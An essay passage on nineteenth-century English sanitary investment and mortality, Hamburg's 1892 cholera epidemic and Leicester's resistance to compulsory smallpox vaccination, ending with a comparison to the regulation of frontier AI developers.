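Chapman (2019), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline, 1861–1900*, made that comparison for most of urban England and Wales. He used the accounts of about 900 town authorities and the death rates of the districts around them in each decade from the 1860s to the 1890s. He measured investment by each town's outstanding debt per head, because towns borrowed for nearly everything they built.

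At first, investment seemed harmful, since places with more debt had higher death rates. This was probably because unhealthy towns had more need of sewers. Chapman therefore compared each district with its own past and removed the changes that all districts shared. If death rates fell by 3 per 1,000 in districts that invested heavily and by 2 per 1,000 in other districts, only the extra 1 per 1,000 would count in favour of investment. On this basis, investment explained about 30 per cent of the fall in urban mortality.

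Even this estimate might be too low. If a town built sewers just as crowding was making it less healthy, the sewers would seem less effective than they were. To get around this problem, Chapman used each town's debt in the previous decade as an instrument, which is something that affects how much a town has invested but has no other effect on deaths. A town's debt in the 1870s helps to predict its infrastructure in the 1880s, but the town could not have borrowed that money in response to an unexpected outbreak in the 1880s. When he used only the part of investment that earlier debt predicted, his estimate rose to as much as 60 per cent.

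An instrument of this kind fails if the same problem lasts from one decade to the next. A town on badly drained land might have borrowed in the 1870s because it was unhealthy, and still been unhealthy for the same reason in the 1880s. Chapman acknowledges this risk in the 2018 manuscript of the article and reports a test suggesting that such conditions did persist. In the 2017 version, Chapman called the result with the instrument an upper bound and estimated 22 to 25 per cent without it. It seems safest to treat 60 per cent as the most that investment could have contributed.

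Some of Chapman's other checks support his finding. Investment had no measurable link with deaths in childbirth or from violence, which sewers should not affect. A town's investment also had no measurable link with deaths in the surrounding countryside, so the finding probably doesn't just reflect local weather or better knowledge of hygiene. The link was strongest for deaths from cholera, diarrhoea and typhoid, and investment could account for roughly the whole decline in these deaths between 1871 and 1900.

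Town debt is a rough measure of sanitation, though. After 1884, when the accounts became more detailed, water and sewers each made up about a quarter of the debt. The rest included gasworks and, later, trams. Debt also shrinks as a town repays it, so a town that had borrowed £10,000 for a sewer and repaid half would appear to have invested only £5,000.

The accounts also leave out spending by private water companies. Chapman compares Hull and Sunderland, which had similar life expectancy in the 1860s. By the 1890s people in Hull could expect to live three years longer than people in Sunderland, and Hull was spending £6.6 a head on sanitation, against £3.2 in Sunderland. But a private company supplied Sunderland's water throughout the period, according to *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* (Aidt, Davenport and Gray, 2022). The company's spending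 on reservoirs and pipes would not appear in the council's accounts, so the figures probably exaggerate the difference in spending between the towns.

### Places where borrowing and deaths did not match

Harris and Hinde were less convinced that investment explained the decline. They collected the loans that central departments or Parliament had approved for water and other health purposes since 1817. They looked at thirteen areas that Woods had singled out for their large contribution to the fall in deaths from diarrhoea and typhus. The table shows six of these areas, with loans in 1900 prices and deaths from cholera, diarrhoea, dysentery, typhoid and related fevers.

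| Area | Loans per head, 1861–70 | Loans per head, 1871–80 | Deaths per 1,000, 1861–70 | Deaths per 1,000, 1881–90 | Fall in death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester and Prestwich | £2.94 | £8.97 | 4.31 | 1.49 | 65% |
| Liverpool | £3.20 | £6.14 | 6.08 | 2.13 | 65% |
| Leeds | £3.43 | £2.40 | 3.78 | 1.45 | 62% |
| Salford | £1.75 | £4.45 | 3.80 | 1.90 | 50% |
| Walsall | £0.00 | £0.50 | 3.09 | 1.36 | 56% |
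| Neath and Pontardawe | £1.32 | £0.17 | 2.79 | 0.64 | 77% |
| England and Wales outside London | £0.77 | £1.76 | 1.93 | 0.90 | 53% |

Manchester, Liverpool and Leeds borrowed heavily, and their death rates fell faster than average. But Neath had the largest fall after borrowing very little in the 1870s, and Salford's death rate fell by slightly less than average although it borrowed much more.

Part of the mismatch comes from the data. The loan figures show what towns had permission to borrow, and some towns may never have used that permission. A town could also benefit from its neighbour's spending, as Salford did by buying water from Manchester. Woods chose the thirteen areas because deaths there had fallen a lot, so his sample leaves out places that invested and saw no improvement. Harris and Hinde concluded only that the link between loans and deaths was inconsistent, not that the big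 cities had wasted their money.

Changes in diagnosis also made the early improvement look larger than it was. Until 1869 official returns counted typhus, which lice carry, together with typhoid, which often spreads through water. Typhoid then got its own heading, which Woods's categories left out, so the death rate he was studying seemed to fall by 48 per cent between the 1860s and the 1870s. With typhoid included, it fell by about 29 per cent.

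A 2019 study by Hinde and Harris compared deaths in town and country across 588 areas. Towns received most of the sanitary investment, so if it was the main cause, deaths from waterborne disease should have fallen faster there. Deaths from diarrhoea followed different paths in town and country. But deaths from typhus and typhoid, which the study had to combine, fell in parallel, as did deaths from tuberculosis. Town sewers can't explain the rural decline in deaths from these diseases.

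This finding is compatible with Chapman's. He removes any decline that all districts shared and tests whether death rates fell further where towns invested more. Something else, such as better food or cleaner habits, could have reduced deaths everywhere while sanitation reduced them further in some towns. But this finding makes it harder to believe that sanitation caused most of the national decline.

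### Why sewers needed water

Aidt and colleagues had better data than earlier researchers, but on fewer places. The earlier work had mostly used deaths in registration districts, which often combined a town with the villages around it. Aidt and colleagues found weekly death counts for the 16 largest towns outside London, covering the same areas as the councils that built the waterworks and sewers. They also added up what each council had spent on these works, year by year, instead of using its remaining debt as a measure of spending.

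Sewers on their own could account for about 13 per cent of the fall in deaths from all causes between 1880 and 1909. Investment in water had no clear separate effect in these years, but sewers reduced deaths more in towns that had also invested in water.

The way these diseases spread may explain why. Germs from faeces can reach people through water, but also on hands, food or the feet of flies. In a set of historical outbreaks where researchers had identified the germ, water spread 83 per cent of outbreaks of the deadliest form of cholera and 74 per cent of typhoid outbreaks, but 20 per cent or less of outbreaks of some milder germs that cause diarrhoea. Clean water could therefore prevent much cholera and typhoid, while preventing the diarrhoea that killed many infants might depend more on removing waste from around the home. Water closets did that, so Chadwick was right to insist that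 water supply and sewers belonged together, although his concern was foul air.

Aidt and colleagues could track investment in water in Leeds, Liverpool, Manchester and Salford from the 1840s. Higher investment was associated with lower death rates among infants and young children between 1845 and 1884, but the link was much weaker afterwards. The first clean supply probably helped more than later additions, though four towns are too few for much confidence. If this is right, a study that starts in 1880 misses some of the largest gains, because by then cholera had almost disappeared and typhoid had already fallen sharply.

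Later spending is also hard to interpret. When Birmingham took over its private waterworks in 1876, it spent a large sum without immediately improving anyone's water. It later brought water from Wales because its wells could no longer supply a growing city. The old water had been clean, so the new supply prevented a decline in quality, and comparing death rates before and after would show little benefit.

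If the death rate in a town of 100,000 people fell from 22 to 18 per 1,000, as the national rate did between 1851 and 1900, 400 fewer people would die each year. Sanitation would account for 52 of them if it caused 13 per cent of the fall, 120 if it caused 30 per cent, and 240 if it caused 60 per cent. Even the lowest figure would be a good return on the money spent on a sewer. The estimates cover different years and places, so they could all be roughly right for their own period.

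American researchers have recently become more cautious about how many lives clean water saved. In 2005 David Cutler and Grant Miller credited filtration and chlorination with nearly half the fall in death rates in major American cities in the early twentieth century, and estimated that the benefits were 23 times the cost. *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, by Anderson, Charles and Rees, re-examined water treatment in 25 major cities between 1900 and 1940, along with sewage treatment and strict milk standards, and found that none of these measures contributed substantially to the fall in death rates.

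Their result shows the risk of relying on one impressive estimate, but it does not apply directly to Victorian England. American cities often began filtering their water after much else had already improved, and a filter could clean most of a city's supply at once. English towns were extending pipes and sewers street by street, sometimes to people who had neither. Even in America, researchers generally agree that filtering water reduced typhoid and disagree mainly about its effect on other deaths.

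Together, these studies make it likely that English sanitary works saved many lives, but they don't establish that the works caused most of the fall in mortality.

### When towns borrowed

None of these mortality studies compares towns that built sanitary works under orders with towns that built them by choice. The timing and source of the loans are the best evidence of who was responsible for the works.

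Szreter's figures were £11 million for 1858 to 1870 and £84 million for 1871 to 1897. The annual average rose from about £850,000 to £3.1 million, nearly four times as much. The increase looks like a success for central control, since Parliament created the Local Government Board in 1871 and imposed new duties on towns in 1872 and 1875.

Harris and Hinde confirmed the total but corrected several details. Szreter had put the urban share at £65 million, but it was at least £75 million. He also described the money as coming from central funds, but most of it came from private lenders. According to an 1874 return for 373 smaller urban districts, insurance companies and private individuals had each provided nearly two-fifths of the districts' outstanding loans, and the Public Works Loan Board, the government's own lender, about a sixth. Some of the money went on gas, lighting and other things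 with little connection to health.

The largest correction is to add loans under local Acts of Parliament, which Szreter's figures left out. Towns sought these Acts without being ordered to by London. Between 1876 and 1914 the Acts approved £158 million of loans, almost as much as the £160 million that the Local Government Board approved for towns under the main public health laws from 1871. Both totals include some spending unrelated to health, but local Acts were particularly important for water, which took about two-fifths of the money.

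The years of the General Board of Health are harder to interpret. Centrally approved loans for water and health works rose from almost nothing in 1850 to £531,000 in 1854, then fell to £163,000 in 1859. Harris and Hinde suggest that Chadwick's removal and the end of his Board may have caused the decline. If so, central pressure had been working, and Parliament ended it too soon.

However, loans under local Acts also fell, from £4.4 million in 1850–54 to £1.9 million in 1855–59. Towns did not need the Board's approval for these loans, so something besides the Board's fall was probably discouraging them from borrowing. The keenest towns may also have borrowed what they needed by 1854.

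Centrally approved loans did not pass their 1854 peak until 1865, the year before the Sanitary Act gave government its default power, the first means of compelling a town to build a sewer. Acts of 1863 and 1864 had made loans available for public works in the textile districts, where the American Civil War had cut off supplies of cotton. The recovery in lending therefore began before the default power existed, with money to relieve an economic crisis.

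### Law, cheap credit and voters

Borrowing increased again after the Acts of 1872 and 1875, but these laws came with government loans at lower interest rates than private lenders charged. In *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales*, Chapman notes that the Public Works Loan Board financed almost half of local boards' spending on water and sewers between 1872 and 1876. The rise in borrowing during the 1870s therefore cannot show how much towns would have done in response to the law alone.

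Later years provide a better test, because credit tightened while the legal duties stayed much the same. In 1879 the Treasury, worried about local debt, raised the rate on many government loans from 3.5 per cent to as much as 4.25 per cent, and the government limited their size to £100,000. The Local Government Board approved £3.1 million of urban loans in 1877 but only £1.8 million in 1887. Falling prices explain part of the drop, and some towns had finished their main works, but the legal duty to provide sewers did not keep borrowing up.

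Many towns had also not done what the law expected. By 1885 only 64 per cent had outstanding loans for sewers and 40 per cent for water, although some towns without water loans relied on private companies. By 1903 this had risen to 80 per cent for sewers and 55 per cent for water. Towns invested more between 1890 and 1903 than in the previous 15 years, and credit was much cheaper by then. Councils' average interest rate fell from 4.0 to 3.4 per cent during the 1890s, which would cut the yearly repayment on a thirty-year loan of £10,000 from about £578 to £537.

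Chapman used annual accounts from more than 800 towns to estimate how much this mattered. Simply comparing towns might mislead, because a well-run town could both borrow more cheaply and be more willing to build. He needed something that affected a town's interest rate but not its demand for sewers, so he used its earlier debts to the Public Works Loan Board. Private lenders worried that the government would be repaid before them, and the Board made it difficult to repay old loans early. Towns that had borrowed from the Board before 1887 therefore benefited less when interest rates fell.

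By this method, cheaper credit explained about 13 per cent of all sanitary investment between 1887 and 1903, with a larger effect in small towns. A simple comparison suggests that the investment reduced infant mortality in a typical town by about 5 per cent, while the estimate using the instrument is about 20 per cent. The larger figure is uncertain, and once Chapman allowed for differences in towns' wealth and revenue, he could no longer rule out an effect of zero.

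Cheap credit was therefore one cause among several. Richer towns invested more, but the average value of taxable property per head rose by only about 40 per cent between 1887 and 1903, while investment grew several times over. Wider voting rights don't easily explain the growth of the 1890s either, since the main reforms came earlier and Chapman's study of the franchise found that giving the vote to the poorest men tended to reduce spending.

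Central government helped most by making it easier for willing towns to borrow. It lent money, inspected plans and required audits, which probably reassured private lenders. But it also made borrowing harder, because until 1890 a town needed a local Act to issue bonds, which were cheaper than ordinary loans. Many small towns could not afford to obtain an Act. Chapman thinks Parliament could have had sanitary works built sooner by subsidizing loans or simplifying these rules.

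Supporters of compulsion can fairly reply that England hardly tried it, because the government rarely used its default power. The loans show that towns built much without orders, but they don't show what orders would have achieved in the towns that built nothing.

### Hamburg and Altona in 1892

Hamburg's cholera epidemic of 1892 is the strongest case against letting a city refuse sanitary reform. Hamburg was a self-governing state within the German Empire, while neighbouring Altona belonged to Prussia. Hamburg drew its water from the Elbe upstream of the city and let the dirt settle in basins, but the tide could carry sewage up to the intake. Altona drew dirtier water from downstream of Hamburg's sewers, but its sand filters removed most of the bacteria.

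Cholera killed about 8,600 of Hamburg's roughly 640,000 people, or 13 per 1,000. Altona lost about 300 of its 145,000, or 2 per 1,000, and some of them had probably caught the disease in Hamburg. At Altona's death rate, Hamburg would have lost about 1,300 people. The two cities had the same climate and similar housing, so neither is likely to explain the difference.

Hamburg's rulers had been discussing filters for about twenty years. Merchants and property owners dominated the city's government, and property owners had reserved seats in its assembly. Neither group wanted to pay for filters, and landlords also resisted the water meters that officials wanted in order to reduce waste. The historian Richard Evans puts much of the blame on this form of government. Many local doctors also followed Max von Pettenkofer, who thought cholera depended on soil conditions, so they saw filters as less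 urgent. The city approved the works in 1890, too late to finish them before the epidemic. When cholera came, officials took several days to admit it, knowing the news would disrupt the port's trade.

The imperial government sent Robert Koch, the bacteriologist who had identified the cholera bacterium in the 1880s, to advise the city. But it had no national epidemic law that let it make a city clean its water. A bill introduced in 1893 stalled, and the Imperial Epidemics Act did not pass until 1900. The Act required doctors to report cholera and several other dangerous diseases, put public water supplies under state inspection, and made local authorities fix dangerous faults.

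The epidemic had already persuaded Hamburg to filter its water, and its filters opened in May 1893, seven years before the Act. Altona had not needed an order from Berlin either, because it drew its water from below Hamburg's sewers and had an obvious reason to filter it. But Hamburg had ignored its neighbour's example for decades, and perhaps 7,000 people died as a result. Parliament had required London's companies to filter river water since the 1850s, so a similar German law would have needed no new science.

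## Compulsory vaccination and the refusal of Leicester

English governments rarely forced a town to build sewers, but from 1853 they tried to make all parents in England and Wales have their babies vaccinated against smallpox. The evidence for vaccination was better than Chadwick's evidence for drains, and most doctors still supported compulsion in 1907. By then, however, Parliament had made it easy for parents to refuse. Leicester probably did more than any other town to weaken the law.

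### What the vaccination Acts required

In 1796 Edward Jenner, a Gloucestershire doctor, infected a healthy eight-year-old boy with cowpox, a disease that dairymaids caught from cows. Six weeks later he inoculated him with matter from a smallpox sore, and the boy did not develop smallpox. Jenner published his results in 1798, and doctors across western Europe soon took up vaccination. The protection wore off, although Jenner had thought it was permanent, so adults needed a second vaccination, which the Acts did not require.

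The 1853 Act required infants to be vaccinated by the age of three months. An 1867 Act gave control of vaccination districts to the Poor Law guardians, the elected local boards that ran poor relief. The Badsey Society, a local history group, notes that an 1871 Act added vaccination officers. These officers looked for parents who had not complied and took them to court. Magistrates could fine a parent repeatedly over the same child until the child turned 14.

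Parents who didn't pay their fines could lose their furniture or go to prison, but no official could vaccinate a child by force. A family with money could pay the fines and keep its children unvaccinated, which was much harder for poor families. In March 1887, according to Hansard, one of Leicester's MPs told the Commons that a police sergeant had threatened to seize a man's goods over a fine and costs of 22s. 6d. for refusing to have his child vaccinated, even though the child had died almost ten months earlier.

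At first the law appeared to work. *An ‘arsenal for the supply of ammunition for the defence of vaccination’* (Newsom Kerr, 2025) reports that less than 5 per cent of infants in England and Wales went unvaccinated in 1873.

### How Leicester turned against the law

Leicester had obeyed the Acts as well as most towns, but smallpox killed 346 people there in 1872. *Leicester and the Anti-Vaccination Movement 1853-1889* (Ross, 1967) argues that this apparent failure of vaccination made people first apathetic and then hostile. Many of the adults had probably lost the protection they gained as infants, so the epidemic did not show that the vaccine was useless. But officials had promised safety, and people could see vaccinated neighbours falling ill.

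Prosecutions in Leicester rose from 2 in 1869 to 1,154 in 1881. Between 1869 and 1884 the courts sent 61 people to prison, most of whom could have paid a fine instead. *Anti-vaccination movements in the world and in Brazil* (Oliveira, Cardoso and colleagues, 2022) quotes a local newspaper's account of a crowd that followed a young mother and two men to the police station and cheered as they entered the cells.

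Vaccination fell despite the prosecutions. In 1873 doctors successfully vaccinated 3,730 of the 4,446 children born in the town, or 84 per cent. In 1883 they vaccinated 1,732 of 4,819, or 36 per cent. By February 1885 more than 4,000 parents were facing prosecution, according to a question in Hansard.

On 23 March 1885 opponents of the Acts marched through Leicester with delegates from more than fifty other towns. According to *Anti-Compulsory Vaccination Demonstration at Leicester*, a newspaper report from that May, people who had been to prison came first, followed by parents who had lost their goods, parents who had paid fines, sympathetic guardians, and unvaccinated children on ponies. Marchers carried a child's coffin, repeatedly hanged a model of Jenner, and burned a copy of the Acts in the market place. The newspaper put the crowd there at about 50,000, while Newsom Kerr gives at least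 80,000 for the day.

At the next election of guardians, in 1886, opponents of compulsion won a majority, and Leicester stopped prosecuting parents. The central government could do little to change the guardians' minds. In the 1870s a court had ordered the guardians of Keighley, in Yorkshire, to enforce the Acts and jailed them when they refused. They were soon out on bail, and Keighley went on ignoring the law.

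### Notification, isolation and watching contacts

From 1877, Leicester's health officials developed an alternative to compulsory vaccination that became known as the Leicester method. It still involved some compulsion, since a local Act of 1879 required householders and doctors to report cases of smallpox, with a penalty of up to £10 for wilfully failing to do so.

The fullest description of Leicester's system is in the final report of the Royal Commission on Vaccination, which appears in the New Sydenham Society's *A Report on Vaccination and Its Results*. When the health office received a report of smallpox, it telephoned the hospital, which sent an ambulance. An inspector went to the house and urged the patient to go to the smallpox ward and everyone else to move to quarantine wards nearby. He also asked about the patient's movements and contacts over the previous fortnight. Staff disinfected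 the house and burned or steamed the clothing.

The inspector could not force healthy people into quarantine, but persuasion usually worked, and the town sometimes paid them compensation. He made daily visits to those who stayed at home. Between 1877 and 1891 the town quarantined 183 people and treated 103 smallpox patients in hospital.

Opponents of vaccination tended to leave out the revaccination of health staff when they described Leicester's method. James Glover, a physician who had investigated the town for the medical journal *The Lancet*, wrote in *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* (1894) that the medical officer, inspectors and nurses had all been revaccinated so they could go near patients safely. He challenged the town to replace them with unvaccinated staff. He also said that people living with a patient had to be revaccinated, but the Commission found that most contacts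 declined the offer.

The method also restricted people who were not ill. The Medical Officer of Health for Woolwich (1901) called quarantine of contacts "the only effective alternative to vaccination" but thought local people would rather have the vaccine than be shut up at home. Leicester's families preferred quarantine, perhaps because it affected only a few households and lasted two weeks, while the Acts applied to every baby.

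### The outbreaks in Leicester, Gloucester and Sheffield

Leicester's method faced a serious test in 1892 and 1893, when tramps brought smallpox into the town a dozen times. The hospital normally kept 28 beds for smallpox, but the hospital was already full of children with scarlet fever when the first smallpox patients arrived. Thirteen of those children caught smallpox. By May 1893 the quarantine wards had run out of room, and inspectors went back to watching contacts at home.

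The outbreak reached 193 households but caused only 357 cases and 21 deaths. In the 170 households where the first patient went to hospital, about 9 per cent of the other residents caught smallpox, compared with 33 per cent where the patient stayed at home. Removing the patient early also seemed to help. Of the houses with no further cases, 60 per cent had sent the first patient away by the fifth day of illness, against 38 per cent of the houses where the disease spread. Families who kept a patient at home may have differed in other ways, such as having less space, so isolation may not explain the whole gap.

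Gloucester's guardians had stopped prosecuting in 1887, and nearly 85 per cent of the city's children were unvaccinated when smallpox spread there in 1895 and 1896. The National Anti-Vaccination League, the main campaigning body, used posters to tell people to avoid the isolation hospital and nurse the sick at home. At the height of the panic, the guardians voted to enforce the law again. A committee under Francis Bond, medical officer for the surrounding rural district, went door to door and gave nearly 35,000 first or repeat vaccinations within two months, in a city of 42,000 people.

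The Commission also studied Sheffield, where vaccination was better than in most large towns but where the hospital soon ran out of beds.

| Outbreak | Vaccination of children | Isolation of patients | Cases | Deaths | Deaths per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield, 1887–88 | Better than in most large towns | Prompt at first, then too few beds | 6,088 | 589 | 10 |
| Leicester, 1892–93 | Most recent infants unvaccinated | Prompt in most households | 357 | 21 | 6 |
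| Gloucester, 1895–96 | Nearly 85% of children unvaccinated | Campaigners urged people to avoid the hospital | 1,981 | 434 | 22 |

Leicester and Gloucester had both largely given up vaccinating infants, so that alone cannot explain why Gloucester lost about one in every hundred of its people. Leicester had more than three times Gloucester's population but less than a fifth as many cases, probably in large part because it isolated patients faster. Sheffield's epidemic suggests that vaccinating infants could not prevent a large outbreak if patients stayed at home. But Sheffield was several times the size of Gloucester, so its epidemic was much smaller in proportion to its population.

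The deaths are harder to compare because smallpox was unusually mild in Leicester. It was mild even among people old enough to have grown up when the town still vaccinated its children, so Leicester was partly lucky. The vaccine also protected people within the town. *Progress in Medicine*, a medical journal's summary, reports that 1 of 178 vaccinated patients died in Leicester, against 19 of 153 unvaccinated patients. Many of the unvaccinated would have been young children, whom smallpox tended to kill more often, but age is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference in the death rate.

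Leicester's experience also does not show what would happen in a town with no vaccination, because most of its adults had been vaccinated as children, which left fewer people for smallpox to infect. Gloucester's epidemic ended after mass vaccination, but it might have been about to decline anyway, because so many people had already caught the disease.

London is better evidence for isolation. Its smallpox hospitals had been spreading the disease to nearby streets, so in 1885 the authorities began sending nearly all patients to hospital ships about twenty miles down the Thames. Smallpox deaths in London fell from 27.4 a year per 100,000 people in 1877–86 to 1.0 in 1887–94, while infant vaccination fell faster there than elsewhere. Over the same period, the rate in the rest of England and Wales fell only from 3.3 to 2.0.

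### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Commission existed largely because of Leicester, whose MP J. Allanson Picton proposed it in 1889. It took seven years and heard 187 witnesses. J. T. Biggs, an engineer and secretary of the Leicester Anti-Vaccination League, prepared the evidence of more than forty of them. The Commission reported in August 1896 that vaccination protected people and that the state should continue to require it. It praised isolation but did not trust it as a substitute, because nobody could predict how many beds a largely unvaccinated town would need.

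The Commission also found that 122 of the 620 boards of guardians that replied to its inquiry were not enforcing the Acts, although 46 of these said they were waiting for its report. It considered making county councils responsible for prosecutions, but opponents of vaccination might win control of a county and stop enforcement over a larger area. It also considered giving the responsibility to the Local Government Board, but expected violent resistance and perhaps even less vaccination.

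The Commission therefore asked which law would get the most children vaccinated. It thought repeated fines often worked against this goal because they turned an objecting parent into a martyr. Neighbours sided with the parent and formed a local association, which then elected guardians who would not prosecute anyone. To use invented figures, if a town prosecuted 100 objectors and 20 gave in, but the prosecutions led 50 other families to refuse, 30 fewer families would vaccinate their children.

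The Commission had no figures to prove that this was happening, but opposition was strong in a limited number of places and weak elsewhere, as its theory predicted. Evidence from Scotland also gave the theory some support. An official vaccinator there visited parents who had missed the deadline and vaccinated the child at home unless they refused. Scotland had only 22 prosecutions in the second half of 1892, and most of its children were vaccinated.

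The majority of the Commission wanted to exempt parents who honestly objected but still punish those who were careless. Parents would either satisfy a local authority in person that their objection was honest or make a statutory declaration, a formal statement before an official. The Commission assumed that either step would be enough trouble to deter parents with no real objection. It also recommended home visits and suggested trying the exemption for five years.

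Two members thought this too lenient. They wanted a magistrate to hear each objector under oath, and a compulsory second vaccination at age twelve. Four others, including Picton, wanted to end compulsion altogether because keeping it in any form would cause the same anger.

### The conscience clause and Leicester's last stand

In 1898 Parliament passed a new Vaccination Act, which sent public vaccinators to people's homes and included a "conscience clause". The clause gave parents four months from a child's birth to convince two magistrates, or one paid magistrate, that they conscientiously believed vaccination would harm the child. Broad (2022), in *A vaccination romance*, points out that this left magistrates to decide who had a conscience, and that working-class parents continued to suffer most from the law.

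Leicester's guardians still would not cooperate. According to *Biographical Memoir of Mr. Wm. Tebb*, by the American anti-vaccination campaigner Leverson, when their vaccination officer resigned, they refused to replace him unless his successor agreed to prosecute only with their permission. The Local Government Board asked the High Court for a mandamus, an order to carry out a legal duty. Hansard records that in July 1899 a Leicester MP told the Commons that 45 of the 48 guardians, six of them women, expected to go to prison. He asked whether the local gaol had enough suitable room.

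The guardians eventually lost, and Leicester got a new officer. Prosecutions resumed in 1901 after a gap of sixteen years. According to Hansard (1901), a minister explained that the officer had a legal duty to act and needed no instructions from the guardians. An MP claimed that the law applied to the parents of 60,000 children in the town, but the officer was pursuing only a limited number of recent cases.

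The central government had bypassed the guardians, as it had Brentwood's vestry when it laid the town's drains. Unlike the drains, which could keep working after the government left, vaccination needed new parents to cooperate every year.

The town's defiance may also have made it harder to borrow. Biggs (1912), in *Leicester*, says that official prejudice sometimes made loans for public works difficult to negotiate. He was hardly neutral, but his complaint is plausible because officials had considered using loans to put pressure on Kingston upon Thames.

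### The Jenner Society tries persuasion

Francis Bond founded the Jenner Society in April 1896, during the Gloucester epidemic, to answer opponents of vaccination in print. He thought doctors had let false claims spread because they considered public argument beneath them. He typically wrote more than a hundred letters to newspapers a year. The Society distributed hundreds of thousands of leaflets and handbills, some with photographs of children disfigured by smallpox.

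Bond's support for the conscience clause surprised many people. He still wanted compulsory vaccination but hoped the exemption would "disarm the objectors" by ending the prosecutions that won them sympathy. He also thought having to claim an exemption would expose parents who were simply lazy, so the authorities could still prosecute them. The Act left out other measures he wanted, including a second vaccination at age twelve.

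The Society's annual budget exceeded £200 only once, while the League appealed for £5,000 to oppose it. The Society could not persuade Leicester's guardians even to consider distributing its leaflets. The novelist H. Rider Haggard, one of its supporters, tried fiction instead. In *Dr. Therne*, which he wrote in under four weeks in 1898, a doctor wins a seat in Parliament by opposing vaccination, secretly vaccinates himself during an epidemic, and loses his unvaccinated daughter to smallpox. Haggard's publisher expected opponents of vaccination to attack the book and doubted that many people would buy it.

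Newsom Kerr argues that Bond and his allies spent more effort insulting their opponents than finding out why ordinary parents were reluctant to vaccinate. They dismissed leading campaigners as cranks or people with a mental defect. Killick Millard, who became Leicester's medical officer, thought this was a mistake. He blamed much of the hostility on heavy-handed compulsion and arrogant doctors. He said he had learned about people's real objections by reading the campaigners' literature.

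Gloucester disappointed Bond. Its people had accepted vaccination in huge numbers while smallpox was killing their neighbours, but at the next election opponents of vaccination won every contested seat on the council and the board of guardians. More than 80 per cent of the city's infants went unvaccinated throughout the 1920s. Most people there had been willing to be vaccinated in an emergency but did not want the state to require it afterwards.

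### Did exemption save compulsion or end it?

For a few years the conscience clause seemed to work as Bond had hoped. The number of successful vaccinations rose modestly after 1898. Even *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907), an article in the medical journal *The Hospital* that opposed exemptions on principle, accepted that this one had done vaccination no harm. However, home visits and the serious smallpox epidemic in London in 1901 and 1902 may have contributed to the rise.

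The Liberals won the 1906 election, and many of their new MPs opposed compulsion. An Act of 1907 let parents claim exemption by statutory declaration, without going before magistrates. The Commission had suggested this in 1896 but had misjudged how much trouble a declaration would be. *The Hospital* reported that a declaration would cost between 1s. and 1s. 6d., while vaccination meant dealing with a doctor and looking after a sick baby. It argued that a law was not really compulsory if avoiding it was easier than obeying it.

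Infant vaccination then fell from about 70 per cent to 50 per cent by 1912, and to 45 per cent in the 1920s. In *The British Attitude Towards Vaccination Laws*, A Cynical Observer (1913) summed up the law as "You must, but you need not", complained that it encouraged parents to lie about their consciences, and thought it would be better to repeal it altogether. Some compulsion remained for parents who neither vaccinated their children nor made a declaration, and Leicester's officer was still taking people to court in April 1910 (Hansard, 1910).

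One interpretation is that exemption preserved as much vaccination as possible by depriving the movement of martyrs. The League's income and activity dropped sharply after 1907, and one defender of vaccination joked that it was "suffering from the want of persecution". But vaccination fell fastest in these years, when few people were campaigning against it. Another interpretation is that each concession made the next one easier until little compulsion was left. That fits 1907 better than 1898, when parents still had to persuade a magistrate and vaccination did not fall. The difference suggests that the ease of claiming an exemption mattered more than its existence, although fading memories of smallpox could also have made parents less inclined to vaccinate.

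Weaker vaccination laws did not bring the disaster that doctors had predicted, though smallpox remained common for a time. *Small-Pox* (1905) reported 8,229 cases in England and Wales in the year to February 1905, including 560 in Dewsbury, 455 in London and 262 in Leicester. Newsom Kerr describes the main strain of 1901–04 as very mild, though that can't be true of the London epidemic. Cases jumped again in 1922, but a smaller share of patients died than in any earlier outbreak. England was fortunate that a milder form of smallpox became common just as parents stopped vaccinating their children.

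Health officials had also adopted much of the Leicester method. *Annotations* (1911) reports that they were containing an outbreak in London by tracing contacts, but still predicts that the country would one day suffer for its relaxed laws. By 1920 the London County Council wanted medical officers to watch some contacts for 16 to 18 days (*A Question of Contact Isolation*, 1920). Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2024), in *Etymologia*, include the Leicester method in the history of ring vaccination, in which health workers find a patient's contacts and vaccinate them first. Ring vaccination, which later had great success against smallpox, combined Leicester's contact tracing with the vaccine that many parents there had refused. Compulsory infant vaccination did not formally end until 1948, when the law that created the National Health Service took effect.

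## How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

Most parts of sanitary reform have a rough counterpart in AI, but the differences change the lessons we can draw from it. When the English government told a parent to vaccinate a baby or a town to lay a drain, anyone could check whether they had obeyed. It is much less clear what a developer has to do to make a frontier AI model safe, or how an inspector could tell.

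### Matching the parts

| Sanitary reform | Nearest counterpart in AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| General Board of Health | A federal regulator of frontier models | The United States has no such body, and several agencies share the work |
| Filth | Dangerous capabilities | Nobody wanted filth, but customers pay for capable models |
| Sewers and waterworks | Safeguards on models and their weights | Engineers could watch a sewer work, but a safeguard may seem sound until someone attacks it |
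| Death rates | Capability tests and incident reports | A test measures what a model could do, not the harm it has done |
| Inspectors | Outside evaluators | An inspector could walk round a hostile town, but an evaluator needs access to the model |
| Ratepayers | Shareholders and customers | Ratepayers lived among the filth and could vote for the local board |

A town lost almost nothing by washing its filth away, but a dangerous AI capability can have good uses. A model that can break into computers can also find their weaknesses so that the owners can repair them. A regulator that blocks such a model therefore takes away something useful as well as something dangerous, a trade-off that Chadwick seldom had to consider.

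### Who stands where the resistant town stood

If US states are compared to the towns, the conflict is reversed. The General Board wanted more sanitation than many towns did, whereas California and New York passed frontier safety laws before Congress, which may now override them. These states are more like Bolton, which required doctors to report infectious diseases before Parliament did, than Brentwood, which refused to lay drains. This comparison supports leaving room for local rules, either on their own or above a national minimum. Bommasani and colleagues cite tobacco as a warning, because weaker federal regulation preempted states' efforts to respond to the harm.

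An AI developer is more like a slum landlord or a water company than a town council, because it pays for precautions that mostly protect other people. This supports compelling developers to take those precautions. It also greatly weakens Toulmin Smith's argument for self-government, since he was defending citizens, and the public does not elect a company's board. But it also makes it riskier to set standards centrally and leave developers to carry them out, as local bodies did. Because a developer answers to its shareholders, while a town council answered to people who drank the town's water, this arrangement could become self-regulation unless outsiders check the work.

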